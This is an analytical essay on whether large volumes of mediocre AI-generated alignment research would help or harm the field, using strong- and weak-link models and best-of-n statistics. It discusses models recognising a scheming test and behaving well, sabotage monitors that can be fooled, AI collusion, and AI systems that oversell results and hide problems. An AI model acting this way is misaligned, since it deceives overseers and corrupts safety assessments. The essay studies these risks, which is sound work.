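# Would a Flood of Mediocre Automated Alignment Research Help or Hurt the Field?

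## What is automated alignment research, and what would a flood of it look like?

Alignment research develops ways to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. In automated alignment research, AI agents (language models that can run code, use tools and work unattended for hours) propose ideas, run experiments and write up results with little human direction. By 2026, such agents could produce papers faster than people could read them. Much of this work may be mediocre, and it is unclear whether a flood of it would speed up the field, have no effect or damage it.

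### What alignment researchers do

Developers train language models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can instil behaviour that nobody asked for. Many alignment researchers study this by experiment. In one example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained language models on insecure computer code, and the models became notably misaligned. Other work is theoretical. Today's training methods rely on people's ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had already proposed addressing this problem by having two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. They argued that even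 a judge who cannot follow the whole chain of reasoning can rule on the one step that the two sides end up disputing.

Someone also has to judge whether a particular system is safe to use. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the result an overall safety assessment. It combines many pieces of research into an estimate of how likely an AI system is to be dangerously misaligned. Suppose a company has three pieces of evidence about a new model: a few hundred test conversations in which it behaved honestly, a scan of its internal activity that found no sign of deceit, and an experiment on a smaller model. Someone has to decide how much each should count. Nobody can check the answer by releasing the model where it could do serious harm, so the assessment depends on indirect evidence and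 on how someone interprets it.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks, empirical and conceptual research

Some of these jobs are easier to check than others. Bowkis and colleagues adopt a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, who headed alignment at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Real tasks lie on a spectrum between the two.

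Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed, and they put weighing alignment evidence in that class. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem. For example, people are very good at deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down the exact rule.

Tasks can be hard to check for other reasons too. Griffin (2026) points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that some alignment tasks lack *safe* feedback, because the most direct way to learn whether a powerful system would abuse an opportunity is to give it the opportunity. Other tasks just take a lot of resources to check. A commenter on the post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over these much sooner than the other hard-to-check tasks.

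Carlsmith draws a related distinction between empirical and conceptual alignment research. Empirical research can be evaluated with experiments, and a rival interpretation of a result usually predicts something that a further experiment can test. Conceptual research is work that people can evaluate, at the time, only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith includes most work on threat models, the nature of agency and overall safety strategy in this category, along with the 2018 debate proposal, which nobody could test when it appeared. The distinction depends on how people can check the work. Einstein's relativity was an enormous conceptual leap, but it would not count as conceptual research in this sense because people could check it with observation and mathematics.

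Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating ordinary science and a pretty weak one in philosophy and futurism, and is therefore more hopeful about automating the empirical half of the field. However, only some empirical work is crisp, in that a single number either improves or does not. A lot of it just looks crisp. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which agents hunt for bad behaviour in another model. This looks like a mechanical search, but the agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a scenario that might provoke them, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it.

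### The plan to automate the work

In 2022, before AI systems could do this work, Leike argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that people need only build an AI system capable and trustworthy enough to help align its more capable successors, rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves. Leike gave two reasons for optimism. First, a shortage of people to pursue promising projects was holding the field back, and automation would let organisations make progress by using more computing power. Second, evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one.

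OpenAI turned this into a programme in July 2023. It announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, and set a four-year deadline. The goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. The team disbanded before the deadline. Leike left, accused the company of failing to provide the promised computing power, and joined Anthropic to continue the work, according to Booth's (2024) TIME profile, *Jan Leike*.

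Automation at Anthropic has been gradual. At the start of 2025, its researchers still wrote most of their code by hand. A year later, Leike (2026) reported in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's model Claude was writing almost all of it. Claude also ran standard experimental routines mostly on its own, did most of the transcript reading for other models, and had passed the brainstorming interview that the alignment team gives job candidates. In an informal poll, alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

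Later agents carried a project from idea to result. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set a team of them to work on an open alignment problem, at about $22 per agent-hour (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). They chose a problem with a numerical score for success, which most alignment research lacks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten measurable kinds of misbehaviour to reduce (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

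Automation has progressed much less on the fuzzy part of the job. Leike wrote that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year, and that automation might stall on research taste, the ability to tell in advance which directions are worth pursuing. One remedy he suggested was to let the models try many things, even if someone with better taste would know that most of them are uninteresting, then filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. On this view, a flood would be a deliberate substitute for taste, and its success would depend on the filter.

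### Four papers in half an hour

Starting a flood of automated alignment research doesn't require a large laboratory. A writer on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment work first appears, describes an automated research assistant called Liz Lemma in *Automated Alignment Research, Abductively*. The writer had been thinking about chatbots that carry advertising, and gave the assistant two existing papers, one on auctioning sponsored questions and one on incomplete contracts and AI alignment. The only other guidance was a remark about the principal-agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests rather than their own. The assistant produced four complete papers in about 30 minutes.

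One of them, on "query steering", concerns a chatbot that can run either of two web searches for a user, a more informative one or a more profitable one. Its central result is a threshold:

ΔV ≤ wΔB

Here ΔV is what the user loses if the chatbot runs the profitable search, ΔB is the extra revenue, and w is how much the system cares about revenue. If the profitable search brings in 10 cents more and w is one half, the chatbot will steer the user whenever the user's loss is at most 5 cents. This may do little more than restate the starting assumption that a system which puts a weight on revenue will trade away the user's interests at that weight. You can't tell from the formula whether the paper gets any further. The writer asks whether the result is true or useful, and answers, "You'd have to read the paper and find out!"

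The writer then applied the assistant to mainstream alignment papers and lists eighteen more papers it produced, in six batches of three. Judging by the titles, these may contain fewer than eighteen separate ideas. Two concern debates between AI systems that trigger an audit, and several rework the notion of "overlap" in the data from which models learn human preferences. The writer concedes that some assumptions fail and some conclusions do not follow, but thinks the papers have an expected value above zero because the work might otherwise not happen at all. The remaining problem is how to sort them. The writer suggests that perhaps voters could pick winners and a committee could approve revisions, but leaves open whether the voters and the committee should be human.

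At four papers per half hour, one assistant running around the clock would produce 192 papers a day. If a careful reading takes two hours, keeping up would occupy 48 people working eight-hour days. These papers are close to the easiest kind to produce, because most appear to be mathematical models that need no experiments, whereas an agent that trains and tests models also needs computing power for that work. So the flood may well be largest in theoretical work, where a reader can check the algebra but has to judge whether the model describes anything real.

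### Four kinds of mediocre research

Research can be mediocre in several ways, and each harms a field differently. Some mediocre research is sound but trivial. For example, an agent might send a chatbot 10,000 dangerous requests, half of them ending in a full stop and half not, and correctly report that the chatbot refuses both equally often. Nobody will build or decide anything differently because of this finding, and its only harm is the time people spend reading it.

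The value of duplicate work is harder to judge. Suppose an agent trains a small classifier to detect lies from a model's internal activity and calls it a "sincerity index", but the method is already in the literature. This would be useful if the agent had set out to replicate the earlier method, and replication is part of what Leike has in mind. But a reader who does not recognise the duplicate may mistake it for a second, independent discovery and become more confident than the evidence allows.

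Most people who hear "AI slop" picture visibly wrong work. For example, an agent might claim that its training method eliminates deception, while the appendix shows that it tested the model on the same questions it used for training. A competent reader can reject such a paper in perhaps ten minutes, but ten thousand of them would still take one reader more than forty working weeks.

The last kind is persuasively wrong, with errors that are hard to see. Suppose an agent tests a monitor that is meant to catch AI systems sabotaging computer code, and reports that it catches 99% of attempts. The write-up is careful and the statistics are correct. But a single model wrote all the sabotaged code, and the monitor has learned to spot that model's peculiar way of naming variables. Nobody would notice without generating fresh sabotage from a different model, and a company might meanwhile rely on the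 monitor. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes AI systems that already oversell their work, fail to mention problems and make sloppy results look good, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues fear that errors of this sort could carry through into an overall safety assessment.

Whether an error is visible or persuasive depends partly on who is reading. A machine-learning engineer will spot the reused test questions, but an official who sees only a one-page summary will not. The mix of papers also matters as much as the total. A million trivial papers might do the field little harm, while a few dozen with persuasive errors might do serious damage, so whether a flood helps or hurts may depend on the kind of paper.

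In his 2022 essay, Leike wondered what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then what the best of 1,000,000 would. The case for volume starts from that thought, but it holds up only if adding more attempts, most of them mediocre, improves the best one, people or machines can find that one, and the rest don't do too much damage in the meantime.

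## Does progress in alignment depend on its best work or its worst?

In 2023 the psychologist Adam Mastroianni argued that science depends on its best work and that bad work barely matters. If the same is true of alignment research, a flood of mediocre papers is mostly harmless, and one breakthrough among them could make up for the rest. But parts of alignment look more like food inspection, where a single bad item can do serious harm.

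### The case for ignoring bad science

In what Mastroianni calls a weak-link problem, such as food safety, the overall outcome depends on the worst contributions. Shoppers benefit much more from keeping contaminated asparagus off the market than from making the safest asparagus even safer, so it makes sense for inspectors to enforce minimum standards. *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds the examples of computer security and "O-ring" production processes, which are named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

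In a strong-link problem, the outcome depends on the best contributions. Music is an example, because people listen to the music they love and never hear most of the rest. Similarly, a venture capital fund can lose money on nearly all its start-ups and still succeed if one ends up worth a billion dollars.

Mastroianni puts science in the second group because bad theories eventually die out, while better ones survive by explaining more. Scholars once placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, but better theories replaced both ideas. Mastroianni limits this claim to the long run, granting that bad ideas waste money, that frauds can mislead people for a while, and that sorting good from bad can take longer than a lifetime.

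Mastroianni concludes that scientists put far too much effort into keeping bad work out. Together they spend about 15,000 years on peer review every year, and reviewers tend to mark down proposals that are novel, risky or interdisciplinary. A standard that keeps out the worst research can therefore also keep out the best, and nobody notices when a great study never happens. Mastroianni also sees little point in large replication projects, because he thinks most studies don't matter, whether or not they replicate.

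The evidence that gatekeeping has done this damage is fairly thin. Mastroianni quotes Nobel laureates such as the physicist Peter Higgs, who thought he would not get an academic job today. But laureates are the people whose risky ideas worked, and plenty of people with bad ideas presumably have the same complaint. Mastroianni also points out that science has become less disruptive even though the US government spends about ten times as much on it as it did in 1956. The decline could be because scientists have already made the easier discoveries, though Mastroianni rejects that explanation.

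### Tabarrok's model of peer review

Maxwell Tabarrok turned the argument into a simple model, which *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* summarises. The quality of a project's lab work, theory or write-up varies at random, with most projects near the average and a few far above it. A curve converts quality into impact. On the weak-link view, the curve is roughly a straight line, so improving a poor project to average adds about as much as improving an average one to excellent. On the strong-link view, the curve is nearly flat and then rises steeply, so the top few projects account for most of the impact.

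Tabarrok then adds a peer review system that always removes the worse half of the projects. Average quality rises equally in both versions, and on the straight line impact rises with it. Tabarrok concludes that on the steep curve average impact "barely changes", because most of the surviving projects still achieve very little. The gain might then be too small to justify the reviewing.

This conclusion is only partly right. Suppose there are 100 projects. In the weak-link version, their impacts run from 1 to 100, and removing the worse half raises the average from 50.5 to 75.5. In the strong-link version, 99 projects have an impact of 1 and the best has an impact of 1,000. Removing fifty of the weak ones lowers the total only slightly, from 1,099 to 1,049, and the typical remaining project still has an impact of 1. But the average nearly doubles, from about 11 to about 21.

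Whether that helps depends on what the filter frees up. If a funder uses the saved money to back fifty more projects as good as the surviving half, it can expect a second big success. If a journal rejects finished papers that readers would have ignored anyway, the filter achieves nothing. A perfect filter can therefore be very valuable in a strong-link field, provided it saves something scarce. When agents can write a paper for a few dollars, the scarce thing is mostly readers' time.

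Tabarrok notes that the model makes peer review look better than it is, because it ignores reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers also reject some of the best projects, the gain shrinks or turns into a loss. In the funder example, the filter does more harm than good once it has more than about an even chance of rejecting the best project. In the journal example, any chance of rejecting the best project is a loss because the filter brings no gain to offset it.

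The model also leaves out harm. A bad project in it has little impact, but never a negative one.

### When one bad paper does lasting harm

The standard counterexample is a 1998 paper in The Lancet by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues. It linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism based on twelve children, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Fraud and a Broken Publishing System Fueled the Vaccine-Autism Myth*. The data were fraudulent, and Wakefield had undisclosed financial interests. The Lancet did not retract the paper until 2010, according to *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review that compares the episode with a more recent health scare.

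The harm is clearest in Britain. *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom*, another review, reports that the share of two-year-olds with a first dose fell to about 81% in 2003–4 and did not reach 90% until 2011. The review attributes large measles outbreaks in Merseyside and South Wales in 2012–13 directly to the children who had missed the vaccine.

The American evidence is more mixed. *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR* (Motta and Stecula, 2021) found that after Wakefield's paper appeared, a federal database received about 70 more reports of suspected MMR injuries each month. Reports about another childhood vaccine, which Wakefield had not linked to harm, showed no similar increase. But earlier research had found only a small, brief effect on how many American parents refused MMR.

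The United States lost its measles elimination status in November 2026. Maxmen (2026), in *US Has Lost Measles Elimination Status, Global Health Authorities Say*, counts 13 deaths associated with the disease over the past two years. Only 92% of American kindergartners had received the MMR vaccine in 2025–26, and the epidemiologist Katrine Wallace explains in *US loses measles elimination status* (2026) that it takes at least 95% to stop measles from spreading. Wallace partly blames vaccine misinformation, but it is unclear how much of that misinformation goes back to Wakefield.

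Mastroianni replies that understanding the world and making sure everyone believes the right things are separate problems, and only the first is science. Scientists did get the right answer about the MMR vaccine. A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children, for example, found no link with autism. The damage came from what parents and journalists believed in the meantime.

A second reply is that gatekeeping was tried in the Wakefield case and failed. *How the Lancet reviewed the 1998 Wakefield Lancet paper* (2011) reproduces testimony that the journal had received two papers, one describing a new bowel syndrome in children and one attempting to identify its cause. Both went through peer review. The Lancet rejected the paper on the cause and published the one on the syndrome after sending its authors the reviewers' points. So the paper that frightened parents had the approval of a leading journal,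 which probably made it more convincing.

This second reply shows that peer review doesn't reliably stop bad papers, but the ones that get through can still do harm. Mastroianni's own reply is better, and it may well be right about vaccines. It is much less reassuring for alignment, because one of the main purposes of alignment research is to help decide whether to release an AI system. If a company releases a dangerous system because of a bad paper, it won't help much that researchers eventually work out the truth.

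### Someone has to find the errors

Ignoring bad work is safe only if people can tell which work is bad. The luminiferous ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light waves, is on Mastroianni's list of dead theories, and Bowkis and colleagues use it as an example of how poor scientific judgement can be. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted the ether without good evidence, and they gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected their mistake because they could test the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this process works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

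Darwin wrote that false views do little harm if some evidence supports them, but that false facts are much worse because they "often endure long". Smaldino (2022) quotes the passage in a discussion of failed replications. Anyone can argue with a view, but exposing a false fact usually requires repeating the observation, which few people bother to do. When a team of social scientists repeated a set of high-profile studies from Science and Nature, only about three in five replicated, and most of the replicated effects were smaller than the originals.

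Mastroianni thinks the failures are no great loss because most studies don't matter. But someone building on those studies doesn't know which ones to avoid. If a new experiment relies on five published results, each with an independent 60% chance of being true, all five will be true only about 8% of the time. Bad work can therefore slow down the best work, even if only the best work counts in the end. Researchers can check a result before relying on it, but that is the replication Mastroianni thinks is a waste of time.

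Science can ignore its bad papers when someone is testing the important ones and there is time to wait for the results. In alignment research, often neither condition holds. Bowkis and colleagues contrast it with research on AI capabilities, where a team trains a model, measures its performance, changes something and tries again. An alignment team can work this way with a benchmark for flattery, but not on the question of whether a powerful model would turn against its users. An overly optimistic answer to that question could lead to the model's release before anyone finds the mistake.

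### Finding a method and certifying a system

Mastroianni's example from medicine fits alignment well. Medicine is a weak-link problem for someone who needs a wart removed, because an average doctor will do and the patient mainly wants to avoid a bad one. It is a strong-link problem for someone with a terminal illness, who needs the best doctor available and may be glad to try a risky treatment.

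Finding an alignment method is like finding a cure. Suppose a thousand agents each try a different way of training a model to admit its mistakes, and only one works. Every developer can then use that method. Economists call such knowledge non-rivalrous, since one company can use it without leaving less for another. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that advances in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and robustness tend to influence practice across the field, even if intellectual property rules delay their spread.

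This has limits. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety techniques are often closely tied to techniques that make AI more capable, which gives countries a reason to keep them private. A method may also fail on a model built differently from the one its inventors tested. And a bad method that looks good is just as easy to copy as a good one. Still, if people test a method on their own models before relying on it, the 999 failures use up little more than computing power and attention.

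Certifying a system is closer to inspecting food. Suppose a company's case for releasing a model needs all of these to be true:

- The tests cover the situations that the model will meet after release.
- The model did not realise that it was being tested.
- The scan of its internal activity would have picked up deceit.
- The results from a smaller model carry over to this one.
- Nobody changed the model in an important way after the tests.

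An excellent new scanning technique can't make up for tests that miss the most dangerous situations. If five premises each have an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. Making one premise certain would raise this only to about 81%, while lowering one to 50% would cut it to about 41%.

A company could instead base its safety argument on several lines of evidence, each strong enough to justify release without the others. One bad paper would then do much less damage. But the company would have to show that the lines of evidence are independent, and Bowkis and colleagues regard this as one of the hardest judgements in the field.

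### Sorting six alignment tasks

Searching for a training method that reduces a measurable fault, such as flattery, is one of the most strong-link problems in alignment. The team can score each attempt and keep only the best few. More attempts should help, although how much depends on how widely they vary.

Proving a theorem is similar. If an agent produces 500 attempted proofs that a certain form of debate between AI systems favours the honest side, one correct proof is enough, and a computer can reject the incorrect ones if the agent writes them in a formal language. Carlsmith groups mathematics with ordinary science because people have strong, well-established ways of evaluating it. But a safety argument that depends on the theorem also needs real AI systems to meet the theorem's assumptions, and the proof won't show that they do.

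In red teaming, the answer depends on whether the searches find anything. One reproducible case of a model sabotaging code is valuable, however many other searches found nothing. But if every search finds nothing and the company wants to treat this as evidence of safety, the quality of the searches matters a great deal. If 10,000 agents all looked for crude sabotage and none looked for subtle sabotage, their clean reports provide very little evidence about the subtle kind.

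Layering safeguards is mixed too. If a company runs three monitors over a model's work, only one of them has to notice an attack, so the best monitor can make up for the other two. Suppose each monitor misses one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand, but if they all miss the same attacks, they will still miss one in ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to seven alignment techniques and seven ways they could fail, such as AI systems colluding with each other. A flood of new safeguards would help if they failed in different ways, but a hundred variations on one monitor might make people more confident while adding almost no protection.

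Testing a model for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, is mostly weak-link, because one small mistake can ruin the whole test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names its test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. The model then behaves well, and the report looks the same as one on a trustworthy model. A result that does find scheming is less fragile, since researchers can check what the model did.

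The overall safety assessment is the most weak-link task of the six, because it draws on results from the others. Even if every individual paper is correct, the assessment can be wrong if whoever compiles it counts related pieces of evidence as independent. Too much optimism is also a worse error than too much pessimism, because it could lead to the release of a dangerous system rather than the delay of a useful product.

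The same flood can therefore help one team and hurt another. Suppose 10,000 papers include one excellent training method and 50 persuasive errors. A team looking for a method could pick out those 51 papers, test them all, and waste only 50 experiments. A team deciding whether to release a model might cite the same 51 papers as evidence, and may have no safe way to test which 50 are wrong.

The teams' work also overlaps, because once a company trains its model with the winning method, its decision to release the model rests partly on the claim that the method works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which agents worked on ten measurable faults, cautions that its tests are only proxies for how a model misbehaves in real use. It also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A team still searching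 for methods can run that experiment next, but a company would need the result before releasing a model.

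## How much does more volume improve the best result?

A team looking for a training method keeps its best result and discards the rest. More attempts can only improve that result, but the size of the gain depends on how good the attempts are on average, how much they vary, and how closely they resemble each other. For simplicity, suppose someone always recognises the best result. Real judges miss some of the best work, so the gains in practice will be smaller.

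### The best of n attempts

Treat each research project as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The expected maximum, m(n), is the average score of the best of n draws. On a standard normal distribution, or bell curve, the average project scores 0, and about two-thirds of projects score between −1 and 1. The best of 10 projects then scores 1.54 on average and the best of 100 scores 2.51, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. No exact formula exists, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a simple one that works for up to 100 million draws:

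m(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

Going from 10 projects to 100 adds 0.97 to the best score, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.61, even though it takes a hundred times as many extra projects.

More volume improves the best result much more if quality has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme results are rare but not vanishingly so. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a project scores above x is x^(−β), where a smaller β means a heavier tail. If β is 2, one project in 100 scores above 10 and one in 10,000 scores above 100. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that the best score among n projects then grows in proportion to n^(1/β), so when β is 2, a hundred times as many projects make the best score ten times as high.

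| Number of projects | Best score, normal | Best score, Pareto (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 177 |

Jones shows that after n draws, the next one has about a 1 in n chance of beating them all, whatever the distribution. A field that grows from 100 projects to 10,000 can therefore expect to break its record only four or five times. How much each record adds does depend on the distribution. After 1,000 normal draws, a new record typically beats the old one by about 0.3. With the Pareto distribution in the table, a new record is on average twice as good as the old one.

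Some alignment problems also limit how much the best result can improve. For example, a method for reducing flattery can't do better than eliminating it. If methods are equally likely to remove any share of the problem from none to all, the best of 100 will remove about 99% of it on average, and another 9,900 attempts will add less than one percentage point on average.

### Mediocre agents against good researchers

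Suppose people complete 100 projects whose quality follows the standard normal distribution, so the best one scores about 2.51. Suppose agents' projects are worse, averaging −1, but vary as much as the human ones, with a standard deviation of 1. To match the best human project, the agents' best has to be 3.51 above their own average, which takes about 2,600 projects. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour, so at that rate and ten hours per project, the whole search would cost under $600,000.

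Suppose the agents are more consistent, with a spread of 0.5. Their best project then has to be seven spreads above their average, which takes roughly 500 billion projects. At the same price, these would cost about $110 trillion, or around a year of world economic output. The best of 10 billion projects would score only about 2.22, which is not enough.

If the quality of the agents' work instead varies more than people's, with a spread of 1.5, the agents need only about 63 projects to match the people's best result. That is fewer than the people ran, even though the agents' work is worse on average. The best result depends far more on how much the projects vary in quality than on how many there are.

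*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2009) illustrates the same point with two pools of ideas. Every idea in the first pool rates 5 out of 10, while half the ideas in the second rate 9 and half rate 1. Both pools average 5, but anyone who can pick the best idea should prefer the second.

Only variation at the top is useful, though. An agent that writes gibberish half the time also has a large spread in quality, and the gibberish doesn't improve its better papers. Training that stops an agent from making elementary mistakes might reduce its spread and still improve its best work. But training that makes every paper competent and conventional could remove the strange ideas that occasionally turn out to be excellent.

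Volume makes up for low average quality more easily when the distribution of quality has a heavy tail. If quality follows the Pareto distribution in the table and every agent project is half as good as its human counterpart, the best of 400 agent projects should be about as good as the best of 100 human ones. If each is a tenth as good, it takes 10,000 agent projects. This assumes that agents have the same chance of an exceptional success relative to their ordinary work. If they are reliably mediocre, their tail may be thinner, and the bell curve would then describe their results better.

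Girotra and colleagues also tested two ways for groups of four people to generate ideas. In one condition, they worked as a team throughout. In the other, they worked alone first and then discussed their ideas together. The groups that started alone produced about 28 ideas per half hour, against 12 for the teams. Raters scored the business value of their ideas only slightly higher on average (4.79 against 4.52 out of 10), but the difference was much larger for the top five ideas (6.03 against 5.18). Quality varied by a similar amount in both conditions, so most of that larger difference probably came from having more ideas to choose from. However, the increase was only from about 12 ideas to 28, a range in which each extra idea still adds a good deal.

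### When the attempts resemble each other

So far, we have assumed that each project is an independent draw. But agents that share a model, instructions and reading material may have similar ideas and make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between the quality of any two projects. If ρ is 0, one project's failure doesn't help you predict how good the next will be, and if ρ is 1, every project is equally good.

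The mathematics is simple for normal distributions. As a proof in *The graph alignment problem* (2024) shows, equally correlated draws split into a shared part and an independent part. (The "alignment" in that title means matching up two networks, and has nothing to do with AI safety.) With a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the quality of project i is:

√ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ

S is the same for every project, and Eᵢ is particular to project i. Someone choosing the best project can pick the highest E but has to accept whatever S happens to be. Since S averages 0, the expected best score is:

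√(1 − ρ) × m(n)

At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 projects scores 2.29, which is lower than the 2.51 from the best of 100 independent projects. It takes about 3,000 correlated projects to reach 2.51. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of a million projects scores no higher than the best of ten independent ones.

The effects of low average quality and correlation also compound. The agents with an average of −1 and a spread of 1 need about 2,600 independent projects to match the people. If the agents' projects have a correlation of 0.5 and the people's remain independent, the agents need about 1.6 million.

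The shared part also makes a flood riskier. If the agents' common approach happens to be good, nearly all their projects benefit, but if it rests on a bad assumption, running more of them won't help. A laboratory could reduce this risk by splitting 1,000 projects into ten groups with different starting assumptions. If the correlation is 0.5 within each group and zero between groups, the expected best score rises from 2.29 to about 3. How much real agents' ideas converge would have to be measured, but with these numbers a developer would probably gain more from varying the starting points than from doubling the number of agents.

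Jones offers a more hopeful view of volume, because many ideas combine existing ones. If a developer can include or leave out each of twenty alignment techniques, there are more than a million possible recipes, and each new technique doubles the number. When the number of draws grows this fast, even a thin-tailed distribution can produce steady exponential growth in the best result. Jones also cites the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most combinations are bad ones, like chicken ice cream.

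Agents could test far more recipes than people can. But in Jones's model, each recipe's quality is independent of the others', while in practice two recipes that share nineteen of their twenty ingredients will often perform about equally well. A million recipes may therefore provide far fewer than a million independent chances of success. Training a model a million times is also much more expensive than listing the combinations.

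### What scientists' careers suggest

The best evidence on which distribution fits research comes from human careers. Under psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's equal-odds rule, the share of attempts that succeed is roughly constant, both across scientists and across the years of a single career (Sarnecka Lab, 2017). A scientist with 200 papers should then have about four times as many successes as one with 50. If agents followed the same rule with the same success rate, their number of good papers would grow in proportion to their total output.

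The argument depends mostly on that second condition. *Strict Equal Odds* distinguishes the usual mathematical version of the rule, which lets creators have different success rates, from the stricter claim that everyone has the same rate. The looser version can hold whether an agent succeeds one time in ten or one time in ten million.

Data on scientific publishing count against the strict version. *Can the Journal Impact Factor Be Used as a Criterion* (2017) reviews research showing that Swedish scientists who publish more also have a larger number of highly cited papers. But it also describes a core group of researchers who wrote 42% of all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations. A paper from this group was therefore about nine times as likely as a paper from anyone else to pass 1,000 citations, so volume alone doesn't explain the group's success.

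Laboratory studies of creativity are similarly mixed. *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity* (Jung, Wertz and colleagues, 2015) found support for the equal-odds rule. *Not Quite Equal Odds* (Friis-Olivarius and Christensen, 2019) found that the link between the number and quality of people's ideas depended on their openness to experience, a personality trait. Both studies are weak evidence about research that takes months, because coming up with ideas in a laboratory is a much smaller task.

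The most detailed evidence comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least twenty years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. Physicists tend to publish their most-cited paper early or in mid-career only because they publish more papers then.

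This looks like good news for volume, since each paper seems to be another lottery ticket. Sinatra and colleagues tested that idea with a model in which every scientist draws papers from the same distribution, so that the only difference between scientists is how many they write. It failed, because it got the relationship between a scientist's output and their best paper wrong. A second model fitted the data much better:

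citations = Q × p

Here p is the project's luck, which follows the same distribution for everyone, and Q is each scientist's own multiplier, which stays fairly stable throughout a career. Both are log-normally distributed, meaning their logarithms form bell curves. A log-normal distribution has a heavier tail than a normal distribution but a lighter one than a Pareto.

The model implies that a scientist with a Q of 1.2 needs to write at least 100 papers before their best is expected to reach 30 citations. For a scientist with a Q of 10 and the same output, the expected figure is about 250. Doubling the number of papers adds about 7 citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. Both gains are roughly a quarter, and they differ in size because the first scientist's best paper starts with far fewer citations.

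Under the fitted model, ten times as many papers would roughly double the citations of the best one, and a hundred times as many would raise them a little less than fourfold. The scientist with a Q of 1.2 would need about 450,000 papers to match the best of the other's 100. Nobody has tested the model near that scale, and a different tail would change the answer enormously. Still, these estimates suggest that improving the agents, where possible, would help more than running many more of them.

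Later work qualifies the lottery picture but doesn't refute it. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found results consistent with the Q model in other creative fields. But *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that people's biggest successes tend to cluster within a career, and that a constant Q can't explain this. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the random-impact rule held in every comparison group but failed for academics whose careers it aligned by tenure date. The timing of a scientist's best work may therefore depend partly on incentives. If successes do cluster, it makes sense for agents to follow up a promising result with related projects, even though this makes the projects more correlated.

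All of this evidence relies on citations, which measure attention as well as quality. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model in which scientists copy references from each other's papers could also explain the Q model's findings. It cites an estimate, based on how misprints spread, that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. If papers gain citations partly because they already have many, quality could have a thinner tail than citations do. This weakens the case for volume, because extra papers improve the best result less when the tail is thinner.

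### Do alignment researchers add up?

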